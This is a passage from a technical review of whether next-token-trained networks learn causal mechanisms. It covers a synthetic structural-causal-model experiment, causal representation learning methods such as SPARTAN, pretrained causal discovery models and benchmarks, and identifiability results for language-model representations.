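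They also tried something closer to literal recitation. They turned about 16,600 cause-and-effect pairs from a public knowledge base into sentences and answered each question by looking up the most similar sentence. This did about as well as asking GPT-3 directly. For a question about driving style and remaining fuel, the lookup mostly found "driving causes lack of fuel", though for one wording it found that lack of fuel causes driving.

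Both recitation and bad reasoning would produce patchy performance. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. GPT-4, the newest one they tested, got all 20 chain questions right, though they note that it may have trained on the questions, since an earlier version of the work was online. I find another of their results harder to reconcile with the conjecture. They asked about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 got all six questions right where GPT-3 had got none. GPT-4 couldn't have learned facts about these things from an encyclopedia, so it had to apply some general rule to the links in the question. That is more than repeating facts, but much less than finding the links in data.

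Zečević and colleagues reserve the word "understanding" for knowledge that comes from physical measurements. Yet they also write that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, regardless of where the answer came from. I think it is more useful to ask whether a model stores separate answers or stores something from which it can compute answers that were not in its training data, which we can test by experiment.

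### An experiment with interventions in the training data

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept the hierarchy but reject the conclusion about neural networks. They argue that data can be passive, in that the learner doesn't choose what happens, without being observational, since someone else may have intervened. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks to ten inches, then reasons about what a cake might do to her, eats it and grows. A reader of the book gets reports of two interventions, and some reasoning about a hypothetical one, without intervening. In an online thread about the work, Butkus (2025) says that Pearl and Zečević and colleagues grant that text contains causal information, and that the dispute is over whether models do more than memorise it.

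To find out, they built an artificial world of small causal systems with four variables each:

$$V_j := w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} V_i + U_j, \qquad w_{ij} \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

Each $U_j$ is Gaussian noise. A system has ten weights (six possible arrows and four constants), so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ systems, and they used all of them. Each system has a four-letter code. They then wrote two kinds of strings in a made-up language:

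- Data strings give a system's code, up to two interventions, and the values that the variables then took. The values are a single noisy sample.
- Inference strings give a code, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact counterfactual answer for each variable, as a mean and a standard deviation.

For example, if we observe $V_1 = 1.0$ and $V_2 = 1.3$ in a system where $V_2 := V_1 + U_2$, the noise $U_2$ must have been 0.3. If someone had set $V_1$ to $-2.0$, then $V_2$ would have been $-1.7$. An inference string contains the observations, the intervention and the answer, but not the steps used to compute the answer.

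A 12-layer transformer was trained on the strings with the ordinary next-token loss, for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million strings each. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, it saw only data strings and no counterfactual answers, so it could not have memorised those answers. No single data string determines a system, so the network had to combine information from many strings with the same code.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked the model 10,000 counterfactual questions. The table compares its average absolute error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average answer.

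| Systems | Error in the mean: baseline | Error in the mean: network | Error in the standard deviation: baseline | Error in the standard deviation: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings in training | 2.340 | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Data strings only | 2.237 | 0.016 | 0.156 | 0.001 |

Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means the network's answers were nearly always exactly right. It did just as well on the 1,000 systems without counterfactual examples. Judging by the error bars, fewer than 200 of the questions were about those systems, but the gap is so large that the small sample hardly matters. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have inferred the structure of those systems from data strings and combined it with a general method for counterfactuals that it had learned from the other systems.

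They also trained linear probes to read each of the ten weights from the network's activations at the last letter of the code, and tested the probes on systems kept out of the probes' training. In the first two layers, the probes did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. By layer 6, the probes could read the constant in the equation for $V_1$ perfectly. Their accuracy on the other nine weights peaked at between 50% and 77%, mostly in the middle and later layers.

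That is well above chance but short of the network's nearly perfect answers. The network must hold the rest of the information somewhere else, or in a form a linear probe can't read. Butkus mentions that they also used nonlinear probes.

The network might not use a weight that a probe can read, so they tried changing one. They gave the network a question about a system with no arrow from $V_1$ to $V_2$, then adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the probe decoded an arrow with weight 1. The network's answers for the four variables moved to the values that the altered system would produce. This is evidence of recovery in sense (c), where an internal part of the network does the job of a piece of the causal model. I'm a little puzzled that the edit worked so early in the network, since the linear probe for that weight was right less than half the time at layer 3. The original demonstration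 covers one edit to one question, though Butkus says the full paper has more quantitative results.

### What made the task easier

The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict can never acquire a causal model. It doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the training data covered all three levels. They included worked counterfactual answers for all but 1,000 of the 59,049 systems. The network learned counterfactual inference from these examples and then applied it to very similar systems. Each held-out system has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one weight, and nearly all of those neighbours had counterfactual examples.

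The artificial language also had features that ordinary text lacks. A special marker came before every intervention, so the network never had to infer whether someone had set a value or merely seen it. The code showed which strings were about the same system. Interventions assigned random values, which carried no information about anything else.

The fixed order of the variables may matter most. Arrows only run from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and each variable has its own independent noise, so there are no hidden common causes and the hidden-coin system can't occur in this world. Ordinary regression on observational data could therefore recover all ten weights by predicting each variable from the ones before it. The interventions make this easier by spreading the values out, but they aren't logically necessary. A harder test would include systems with hidden common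 causes. The marked interventions would still contain enough information to solve them, since a single record of someone setting $X$ to 1 and $Y$ coming up 0 rules out copying.

Other work supports the narrower point that the prediction objective is not itself the obstacle. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes a transformer trained on millions of simulated SCMs. For each one, it received observational data and had to predict the outcomes of interventions. In use it gets only observational data, and its knowledge of interventions comes from the simulations. But this training can't make the copying system distinguishable from the hidden-coin system. If the two were equally common in the simulations, the best answer to $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ without knowing which system produced the data would be 0.75, which is wrong for both.

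### Does ordinary text supply interventions?

Text describes many human actions, but an action is not automatically an intervention in Pearl's sense. An intervention has to cut the link between a variable and its usual causes, and most human actions leave that link intact because people act for reasons. In the hospital example, suppose the training text consists of thousands of stories in which a doctor gives the drug and the patient lives or dies. A model trained on them would learn that 74% of treated patients survive, but that rate depends on whom the doctors chose to treat.

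Sometimes the text gives the reasons too. If the stories mention blood pressure, one can calculate the survival rates of treated patients with high and with normal blood pressure separately, then weight each rate by that group's share of all patients. This gives 25%, the correct effect of treating everyone. Text also contains reports of randomised trials, in which the treatment is independent of the patient, and statements of what causes what. So the information is often there, but it is mixed with anecdotes that suggest the opposite, and nothing marks which is which.

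Pietsch (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Words as Difference Makers* that language models learn causal structure by John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To find out which switch controls a lamp, one flips a single switch, leaves the others alone, and checks whether the lamp changes. In a language model, the earlier words are like the switches and the next word is like the lamp. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" make a difference to the last word. Varied text supplies the comparisons. Pietsch points out that developers look for text from as many domains as possible and delete duplicates, which makes much more sense if models learn from variation than if they learn by counting repetitions.

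The method depends on what Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition, that nothing else relevant changes between the cases being compared. Someone testing light switches can make sure of this, but nobody does so for internet text, where two passages that differ in one important word usually differ in many other ways. In the coin example, if the text consists of reports such as "X heads, Y heads", then changing the word for $X$ changes the best prediction for $Y$, so $X$ is a difference-maker for the next word. This is also true of the hidden-coin system, where turning $X$ over by hand would do nothing to $Y$. Pietsch does say that the structure in the text matches the world only if the training text is adequately chosen, but most of the problem is working out what counts as adequate.

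*Models with a Cause* (2026) proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens, given standard causal assumptions and the order of the tokens. This model describes how tokens depend on earlier tokens. In a log of events, those dependencies may be close to the dependencies between the events themselves. But in prose, word order is a poor guide to causal order. For example, "The road was closed because it had snowed" puts the effect first.

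Butkus lists real language models and more complex causal structures as open questions. One could get closer to them by removing the artificial language's conveniences one at a time: dropping the intervention marker, letting characters act for reasons the text only sometimes mentions, and adding hidden common causes. If a network still answered correctly about interventions in systems for which it had seen no worked examples, that would be much better evidence about ordinary text.

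## The view that mechanisms must be built in or trained for

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned from a language in which variables appeared in causal order and interventions were marked. Researchers in causal representation learning want to provide this kind of help deliberately. They try to find the variables of a causal model, and the links between them, in raw data such as video. Many causal models fit the same data, so choosing among them requires a further assumption. These researchers would rather build that assumption into the architecture or the training objective than hope that next-token prediction will supply it.

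*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes the trade-off behind this view. A statistical model can be learned from data alone, but it is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A physicist's equations still hold when conditions change, but a person usually has to come up with them. Causal learning aims for something in between, using data and a few general assumptions instead of a physicist.

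### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Two of those assumptions came up earlier with the Austrian and Swiss weather stations. The first, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, is that mechanisms neither influence nor inform one another. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains that mechanisms don't inform one another if knowing one tells us nothing about another. For example, a map of where people live doesn't help us work out the physics of air. The second, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

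As in the Swiss example, a change stays confined to a few parameters only if the model splits the distribution according to what causes what. Suppose each village is either high or low and either cold or mild. In a second region, fewer villages are high, but altitude affects temperature in the same way.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{high})$ | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{high})$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
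| $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{low})$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $P(\text{cold})$ | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| $P(\text{high} \mid \text{cold})$ | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| $P(\text{high} \mid \text{mild})$ | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The top three numbers describe the villages in the causal direction, and the bottom three describe the same villages in the reverse direction. Only one of the top three changes, but all of the bottom three do.

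The gap widens with the number of values. Let $A$ cause $B$, with ten possible values each. The distribution of $A$ has 9 free parameters, because its ten probabilities must sum to 1. The table for $B$ given $A$ has ten rows with 9 free parameters each, which makes 90, so the whole model has 99. The reversed model also has 99. If only the distribution of $A$ changes, the causal model has 9 parameters to relearn. In the reversed model, Bayes' rule gives

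$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)},$$

so a new $P(A)$ in general alters every entry, and all 99 parameters need relearning. With $N$ values, the counts are $N-1$ and $N^2-1$.

### Speed of adaptation as a signal

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses this count to test causal direction. A model needs data roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to learn, so the model with the right direction should adapt faster after a change.

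They tried it on two variables with ten values each. They first trained both models on plenty of data, after which the models were equally good. They then changed the distribution of $A$ at random and let both models adapt by gradient descent, one new example at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Because the difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared, many short episodes are more informative than one long one.

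To learn the direction automatically, they gave the learner a number $\gamma$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(\gamma)$ is its current probability that $A$ causes $B$. After each episode, the learner adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{R} = -\log\big[\sigma(\gamma)\,L_{A\to B} + (1-\sigma(\gamma))\,L_{B\to A}\big].$$

Each $L$ is the probability a model assigned to the new examples while adapting to them. Differentiating $\mathcal{R}$ shows that every step moves $\sigma(\gamma)$ towards the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule after the episode. The learner receives information that something changed, but not what changed.

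The method depends on its assumption about what changes. If $P(B \mid A)$ changes and $P(A)$ does not, the causal model has 90 parameters to relearn and the anticausal model has at most 99, so most of the advantage disappears. Adaptation runs are also slow. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) replaces them with a direct measure of how well the trained models generalise to the new data.

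Next-token loss, summed over a long sequence from an unfamiliar environment, also rewards a model for adapting after a few examples. A corpus of many short sequences, each with one mechanism changed, might therefore give a language model a similar signal by accident, though a corpus from one unchanging environment could not.

### A penalty on links between hidden variables

Bengio and colleagues mostly gave the learner its variables, though they also explored learning an encoder to find them. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) used a sparsity penalty to handle hidden variables. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) traces this line of work, among many others, to the idea of sparse shifts.

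In their setting, each observation, such as a video frame, is an unknown function of some hidden variables. Each hidden variable depends on a few hidden variables from earlier steps and on a few recorded actions. The learner fits a model of the frames along with two graphs, $\hat G^z$ for links between hidden variables over time and $\hat G^a$ for links from actions to hidden variables. It maximises

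$$\log\text{-likelihood} \;-\; \alpha_z \lVert \hat G^z\rVert_0 \;-\; \alpha_a \lVert \hat G^a\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the links in a graph and the $\alpha$s set the price of a link.

Suppose the hidden variables are the positions of a red ball and a blue ball, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one action pushes the red ball and another the blue. A network could store $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ instead and predict the frames equally well. Each push would then affect both stored numbers. Ignoring links from one frame to the next, that makes four links instead of two, so the penalty favours the true positions. Without the action that pushes the blue ball, the penalty can't distinguish the true positions from $z_1+z_2$ and $z_2$, because the red push affects only $z_1$ in the first case and only the sum in the second, which makes one link in each.

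The theorem's condition on the graph rules out such cases. No hidden variable may respond to everything another hidden variable responds to and also affect everything that other variable affects. An action can have more than one target. With three balls and actions that push balls 1 and 2, balls 2 and 3, and balls 1 and 3, each ball has its own combination of pushes, so the condition holds. The condition fails in a graph where everything affects everything.

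The theorem also assumes that the frames lose no information about the hidden variables, that these variables don't affect one another within a time step, and that the influences on them vary enough. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the data distribution with no more links than the true system has found the true hidden variables, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. This is recovery in sense (b). The proof relies on the sparsity of the world's causal graph, and nobody can check the sparsity condition without already knowing the graph. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a dense graph is as identifiable as a sparse one.

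### SPARTAN, a transformer that pays for its links

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) adds a related penalty to a transformer world model, which predicts the next state of a scene from the current one. Each token represents an object. The model builds a new causal graph at each time step. In a scene of billiard balls, it links two balls only when they are about to affect each other. A single fixed graph would be of little use because any two balls can collide, so it would have to link them all.

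In ordinary attention, every object gets some weight, and nothing stops a model from putting weight on irrelevant ones. SPARTAN makes a yes-or-no choice for each pair of objects, with a probability that depends on the current state, and blocks all information where the answer is no. Information can still travel through an intermediate object from one layer to the next, so the penalty has to count indirect routes too. If $A^l$ is the matrix of open links in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

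$$\bar A = (A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I)$$

gives the number of paths from each object to each other one. Training minimises the total number of paths, subject to the condition that prediction is at least as good as that of a fully connected model.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the game Pong, a physics simulator called CREATE, and recorded traffic. The table gives prediction error and graph error, which is the number of links one would have to change to get the reference graph. Lower is better for both, but prediction errors are comparable only within a domain.

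| Model | Pong: prediction | Pong: graph | CREATE: prediction | CREATE: graph | Traffic: prediction | Traffic: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

The ordinary transformer predicts almost as well as SPARTAN but yields much worse graphs, as one would expect on this view. The comparison is a little unfair, though. Lei and colleagues read the transformer's graph from its attention weights, which Wang and colleagues found uninformative in deep transformers, and reading it from gradients might have worked better. Lei and colleagues did use the true graph to choose the threshold that suited the transformer best. The traffic graphs come from human labels, which Lei and colleagues call subjective.

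In another test, which needs no readout, they removed objects that should make no difference and measured how much the prediction error changed. On traffic data, the error changed by about 33% for the ordinary transformer. It changed by 22% for the best earlier method, which trains on altered scenes, and by less than that for SPARTAN.

SPARTAN also adapts quickly. It is trained on environments with altered dynamics, such as stronger gravity, and learns one extra token for each alteration. In a new environment, it keeps all its weights and searches only for a token that fits. With five example trajectories, it had the lowest errors of the models compared, and in familiar environments it often matched a version that was given the environment's identity. The unfamiliar environments combined known alterations or changed the number of objects. There might be no token for something entirely new,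 such as a ball teleporting, whereas an ordinary network would learn it through fine-tuning with enough data.

SPARTAN received objects that were already separated and training data labelled by environment, which made its task much easier. Lei and colleagues do not prove that the graphs are identifiable.

### Training a network to output the graph

A more direct way to train for structure is to simulate many systems with known graphs and train a network to output each system's graph from its data. The network can then propose a graph for a new dataset in one pass. This gives the amortisation that Wang and colleagues hoped for, but through supervised learning on graphs rather than forecasting.

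Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arrow*, trained a transformer on more than 100 million simulated datasets, with up to 100 variables and 2,000 observations each. For each pair of variables, the model gives a probability $\nu_{jk}$ that a link exists, and for each variable a score $s_j$ for how early it comes in the causal order. The probability of an arrow from $j$ to $k$ is then

$$P(j \to k) = \nu_{jk}\,\sigma(s_j - s_k).$$

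The final graph points every link from the higher score to the lower one, so it can never contain a cycle.

On new datasets from the same simulator, Arrow was more accurate overall than the five other methods tested, and roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than its closest competitor. It stayed accurate on new kinds of graph and noise but lost more accuracy when the equations took a new form. On data simulated from four published networks, including gene networks, with only 100 observations per network, its F1 scores were 0.56, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.08. On the hardest network, its graph had 98% as many errors as a graph with no links, still fewer than the competitors' graphs had.

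Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDFM*, used a wider range of simulators, with discrete variables, measurement error, missing values and, in 15% of training batches, hidden common causes. They acknowledge that this does not remove the need for assumptions, and restate a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables fits valid causal models with independent noise in both directions. The network can learn only which asymmetries go with which direction in the systems it trained on. The simulators therefore contain the assumptions that would be explicit in a classical method.

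Their checks support this. They fine-tuned copies of the model on pairs of variables and tested whether it could tell which variable caused the other. Accuracy was about 50% with a linear relation and Gaussian noise, where the direction cannot be determined even in theory, and nearly 100% with slight nonlinearity or clearly non-Gaussian noise. On the full simulated benchmark, CDFM's F1 rose from 0.55 with 500 observations to 0.59 with 4,000, while the PC algorithm's rose from 0.47 to 0.53. Classical methods still scored higher where their assumptions held exactly, as on linear systems. On measurements from a real light tunnel with a known causal graph, CDFM's F1 was 0.73. On 95 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

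Some models of this type don't need the true graphs. *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2025) trains a transformer to produce a graph from which it can reconstruct the data, with a constraint against cycles. The method covers only linear systems that share either a graph or a causal order, so here too the restrictions on the training problems supply much of the structure.

### When the test resembles the training

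*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a concern about all these scores. A model trained on simulated systems may do well on a simulated benchmark because the two simulators are alike. Any public benchmark can also end up in the next model's training data.

They built 1,200 test systems. A thousand are random simulations. A hundred describe practical processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects sheltering and symptoms, and another hundred are built around scientific formulas. They ran 18 methods, including TabCausal, a pretrained model of their own. These are F1 scores for some of them on observational data:

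| Method | Random simulations | Practical processes | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES (classical search) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Arrow (pretrained) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| PC (classical tests) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression in random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

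Arrow does only slightly better on F1 than a control that regresses the variables on one another in a random order, although the control makes far more errors in total. The ranking also conflicts with earlier ones. On Qiao and colleagues' benchmark with 1,000 observations, CDFM scored 0.58 and TabCausal 0.40. On CausalArena's random simulations, also with 1,000 observations, TabCausal scored 0.50 and CDFM 0.42. In both cases, the team that built the benchmark had also built the higher-scoring of these two models.

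The ranking changed again on 13 real datasets. CDFM led with 0.39, TabCausal had 0.34, and FoundCause, the previous leader, lost two thirds of its score and fell to 0.21. A few datasets dominate these averages, and the reference graphs, which come from experts or experiments, could be wrong. Still, such a large drop on real data means FoundCause probably learned something specific to simulators.

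Li and colleagues checked for overlap, however, and found that it made little difference. For each pretrained model, they compared its lead over four classical search methods on the kinds of graph, equation and noise listed in its documentation with its lead on unlisted kinds. FoundCause led by about 60% on both. TabCausal's lead was only 4 percentage points smaller on the unlisted kinds, and the biggest drop for any model was 6 points. So overlap with documented training data does not explain the ranking on simulated systems. But the unlisted kinds were simulated too, so the check can't explain why the order changed on real data.

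The same problem may also appear with larger samples. Most methods improved or levelled off with more observations, but Arrow's F1 fell from 0.36 to 0.33 as the number grew to 10,000. This may be because Arrow had never trained on more than 2,000 observations.

### What this view predicts

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that researchers cannot count on extracting mechanisms from a network after training, because a network trained on prediction may never have learned them. They also argue that modular design alone is not enough. Many large models route each input to a few specialised subnetworks, but these specialise in whatever lowers the loss, which need not match any mechanism in the world. They propose rewarding models for using few mechanisms and for reusing them across systems. They concede that causal representation learning has succeeded mainly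 on synthetic benchmarks, and that scaling up prediction might be enough.

If the view is right, plain next-token training should find mechanisms where the data or the architecture happen to supply the missing constraint, and should fail elsewhere even at the lowest possible loss. The successes so far fit this. Every sequence given to Nichani and colleagues' transformers had the same graph, and Wang and colleagues' forecasters used simulated series in which every cause came before its effect. Training clearly fails on the hidden coin, where nothing in the records supplies a constraint.

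A fair test of this view has to name the constraint in advance, then add or remove it while prediction stays equally good. Otherwise it is easy to credit a constraint after a success and blame its absence after a failure. Researchers have begun to run such tests by keeping only the relations that hold across several environments, by adding biases to models that predict orbits, and by training language models in which most weights are zero.

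## Does the best possible predictor determine the hidden variables?

In Wang and colleagues' time series, the forecaster predicts the same variables that the causal graph connects. A language model instead predicts words, which can depend on latent variables. In a travel diary, for example, the altitude and weather influence the writer's choice of words. Even a perfect next-word predictor doesn't take temperature as an input, so nobody can compute a gradient with respect to temperature. For text, the question is whether a network with the lowest possible loss must represent such latent variables (recovery in sense (b)), and in what form.

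### Different codes, same predictions

By its last layer, a language model has turned the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. It also stores a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$. The softmax function turns these vectors into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

The inner product $f(x)^\top g(y)$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. A token is probable if its inner product with the context vector is larger than other tokens'.

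Now take any invertible matrix $M$. Multiply every context vector by $M$ and every token vector by the inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$. The inner products stay the same:

$$(Mf)^\top(M^{-\top}g)=f^\top M^\top M^{-\top}g=f^\top g.$$

So every prediction stays the same, and so does the loss.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for whether a passage is about a cold place and one for whether it is in French. An English passage about a cold village has the vector (1, 0), and the word "snow" has the vector (2, 0), so their inner product is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41), and the inner product is still 2. (Both vectors turn by the same angle because a rotation is its own inverse transpose.) The passage activates only one coordinate in the original code, so its activations are sparse, but it activates both in the rotated code, where each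 coordinate mixes cold with French. A researcher looking for a "cold neuron" would find one in the original model but not in the rotated one, although the two models make identical predictions.

Other matrices also change angles. Adding the first coordinate to the second moves (1, 0) to (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) where it is, so two context vectors at right angles end up 45 degrees apart. We therefore cannot tell from a model's predictions alone whether it represents two concepts in perpendicular directions.

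Developers often add a penalty on squared length to training, but it does not remove this freedom, because rotations preserve length. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would favour the original code in the example, since the sum is 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). The plain next-token loss contains no such penalty.

### What all equivalent models share

The freedom has limits. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under a "diversity condition", two models with the same predictions and the same number of dimensions can differ only by a matrix $M$ of this kind. The condition is that the context vectors together span the whole space, and that the differences between token vectors do too. (Only differences matter, because adding the same vector to every $g(y)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

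To see why the condition helps, compare each token $y_k$ with a reference token $y_0$:

$$\big(g(y_k)-g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)=\log\frac{p(y_k\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}.$$

If the vectors have $d$ coordinates and $d$ of these differences are linearly independent, this gives $d$ equations for the $d$ unknown coordinates of the context vector $f(x)$. The token vectors and next-token probabilities then determine $f(x)$ completely.

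This makes the result less impressive than it may sound, because the last layer then only recodes the next-token distribution. If the contexts "The road to the high village" and "The road to the low village" had the same next-token distribution, their last-layer vectors would be identical, and no probe could recover the altitude from them. The network can still keep the altitude in earlier layers, where later positions can use it.

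In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow the models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose context vectors have three coordinates, but all token vectors have the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of the context vector has no effect on the predictions, so it could be zero, the length of the passage, or any other function of the words. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that contribute to the inner products. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

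Such unused directions can matter if a model does more than predict the next token. Some recent systems update their hidden state several times before producing a token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, describes a model with perfect next-token predictions whose hidden state also contains numbers that drift randomly and do not affect the output. If the model forecasts its own future state, the squared error from these numbers grows in proportion to the number of steps, so perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Hong also proves that the information needed for the next token is fixed only up to an invertible change of basis, which agrees with the earlier results.

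Marconato and colleagues then ask which of the linear patterns that researchers find in language models must appear in every model with the same predictions. One such pattern involves appending a question to a passage, such as "Is the text written in English?", and measuring the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". In some models, a linear probe can read this answer from the vector for the passage alone. Suppose the probe has weights $W$ and the passage vector is $f=M\tilde f$, where $\tilde f$ is the passage vector in another model with the same predictions. Then the weights $WM$ read the same answer from $\tilde f$, so such a probe exists either in all equivalent models or in none.

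A second pattern concerns pairs of words. Researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that this amounts to a regularity in the predictions:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)}\quad\text{for every context } x.$$

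With $\beta=1$, a context that makes "easy" 20 times as likely as "easiest" also makes "lucky" 20 times as likely as "luckiest". This is a fact about probabilities, so equivalent models must share it, at least in the part of the space that affects predictions.

The table assumes that the diversity condition holds and that the models have the same number of dimensions.

| Property | Do all models with the same predictions share it? |
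|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the answer to a follow-up question | Yes |
| Two differences between token vectors are parallel | Yes |
| Two concepts have perpendicular directions | No |
| A single coordinate responds to a single concept | No |
| The activations are sparse | No |

These results compare models with one another. They don't show that a linear pattern will appear, or that it corresponds to anything that produced the text. Marconato and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about latent variables.

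### A model of text with hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do make such assumptions. In their account, a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic, tense and language, produces both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c).$$

Here $c$ is a configuration that assigns a value to every concept. The concepts may depend on one another through any causal graph without cycles, and several configurations may produce the same text. But given the concepts, the next token must be independent of the context. This assumption is demanding because "Kong" is likely after "Hong" whatever the topic, so "the last word was Hong" would have to count as a concept too.

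Liu and colleagues conclude that the context vector is approximately a linear mix of the log posteriors, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities of the configurations given the context:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b.$$

To derive this, they apply Bayes' rule to the next-token probability and average over the configurations that go with token $y$:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x)+b_y-\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

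The first sum is linear in the log posteriors, and $b_y$ depends only on the token. If the last sum is nearly the same for all tokens, it cancels in comparisons between tokens. A diversity condition then makes it possible to solve for $f(x)$, as before.

The weak point is the last sum. To make it cancel, Liu and colleagues first assume that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. They write $\epsilon$ for the probability that remains for all configurations except the most likely one, and let it go to zero. They also need two further conditions:

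- Total variation. The distribution $p(c\mid y)$ may differ only slightly from token to token, and the permitted difference shrinks as $\epsilon$ does.
- Coverage. For any two of the tokens that the proof compares, $\log p(c\mid x,y_k)$ and $\log p(c\mid x,y_0)$ differ by less than a small number $\delta$, which also goes to zero.

The coverage condition is much stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the difference it limits equals

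$$\log\frac{p(y_k\mid c)}{p(y_0\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(y_k\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}.$$

The concepts' term does not change with the context, so if the whole expression always stays within $\delta$ of zero, the log-odds of the two tokens can vary by at most $2\delta$ between contexts. For example, if "snow" is 1,000 times as likely as the French "neige" in English passages and 1,000 times less likely in French ones, $\delta$ must be at least 6.9. $\delta$ can go to zero only in a language where the context has no effect on the odds of these tokens. The approximation may still hold for ordinary text, but this proof does not establish it.

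Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions in a real language model, using probes for 27 concepts. They scaled the probes' outputs to sum to one and treated them as a posterior. The theory needs $\epsilon$ to be near zero, but they estimated it at 0.75, even using the most concentrated 5% of cases. The product that is supposed to bound the error, total variation times $|\log\epsilon|$, was below 0.09 for every concept, largely because the logarithm of a number near 1 is near 0. With the same total variation and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, it would reach 1.35.

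### A million configurations in a few thousand dimensions

Even if the formula holds, very different posteriors over the concepts could produce the same context vector. Twenty binary concepts have $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ configurations, each with its own log posterior, while the context vectors of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 coordinates. The matrix $A$ would have 4,096 rows and more than a million columns, so it would have no inverse.

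In the May 2025 abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues describe the result as holding "up to an invertible linear transformation". An earlier form of the theorem justified that wording by requiring as many dimensions as there are configurations, which is unrealistic for more than about a dozen binary concepts. The later proof drops this requirement. It inverts only the matrix of token differences, and $A$ can have any number of columns. The ICLR 2026 abstract still has the word "invertible".

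The numbers become manageable if the concepts are independent given the context. Let $\lambda_k(x)$ be the log-odds that concept $k$ is present. The log posterior of a configuration is then

$$\log p(c\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}c_k\,\lambda_k(x)+s(x),$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $s(x)$ is the same for every configuration. Comparing two tokens cancels $s(x)$, because the probabilities in $p(c\mid y_k)$ and $p(c\mid y_0)$ both add up to one. What remains is

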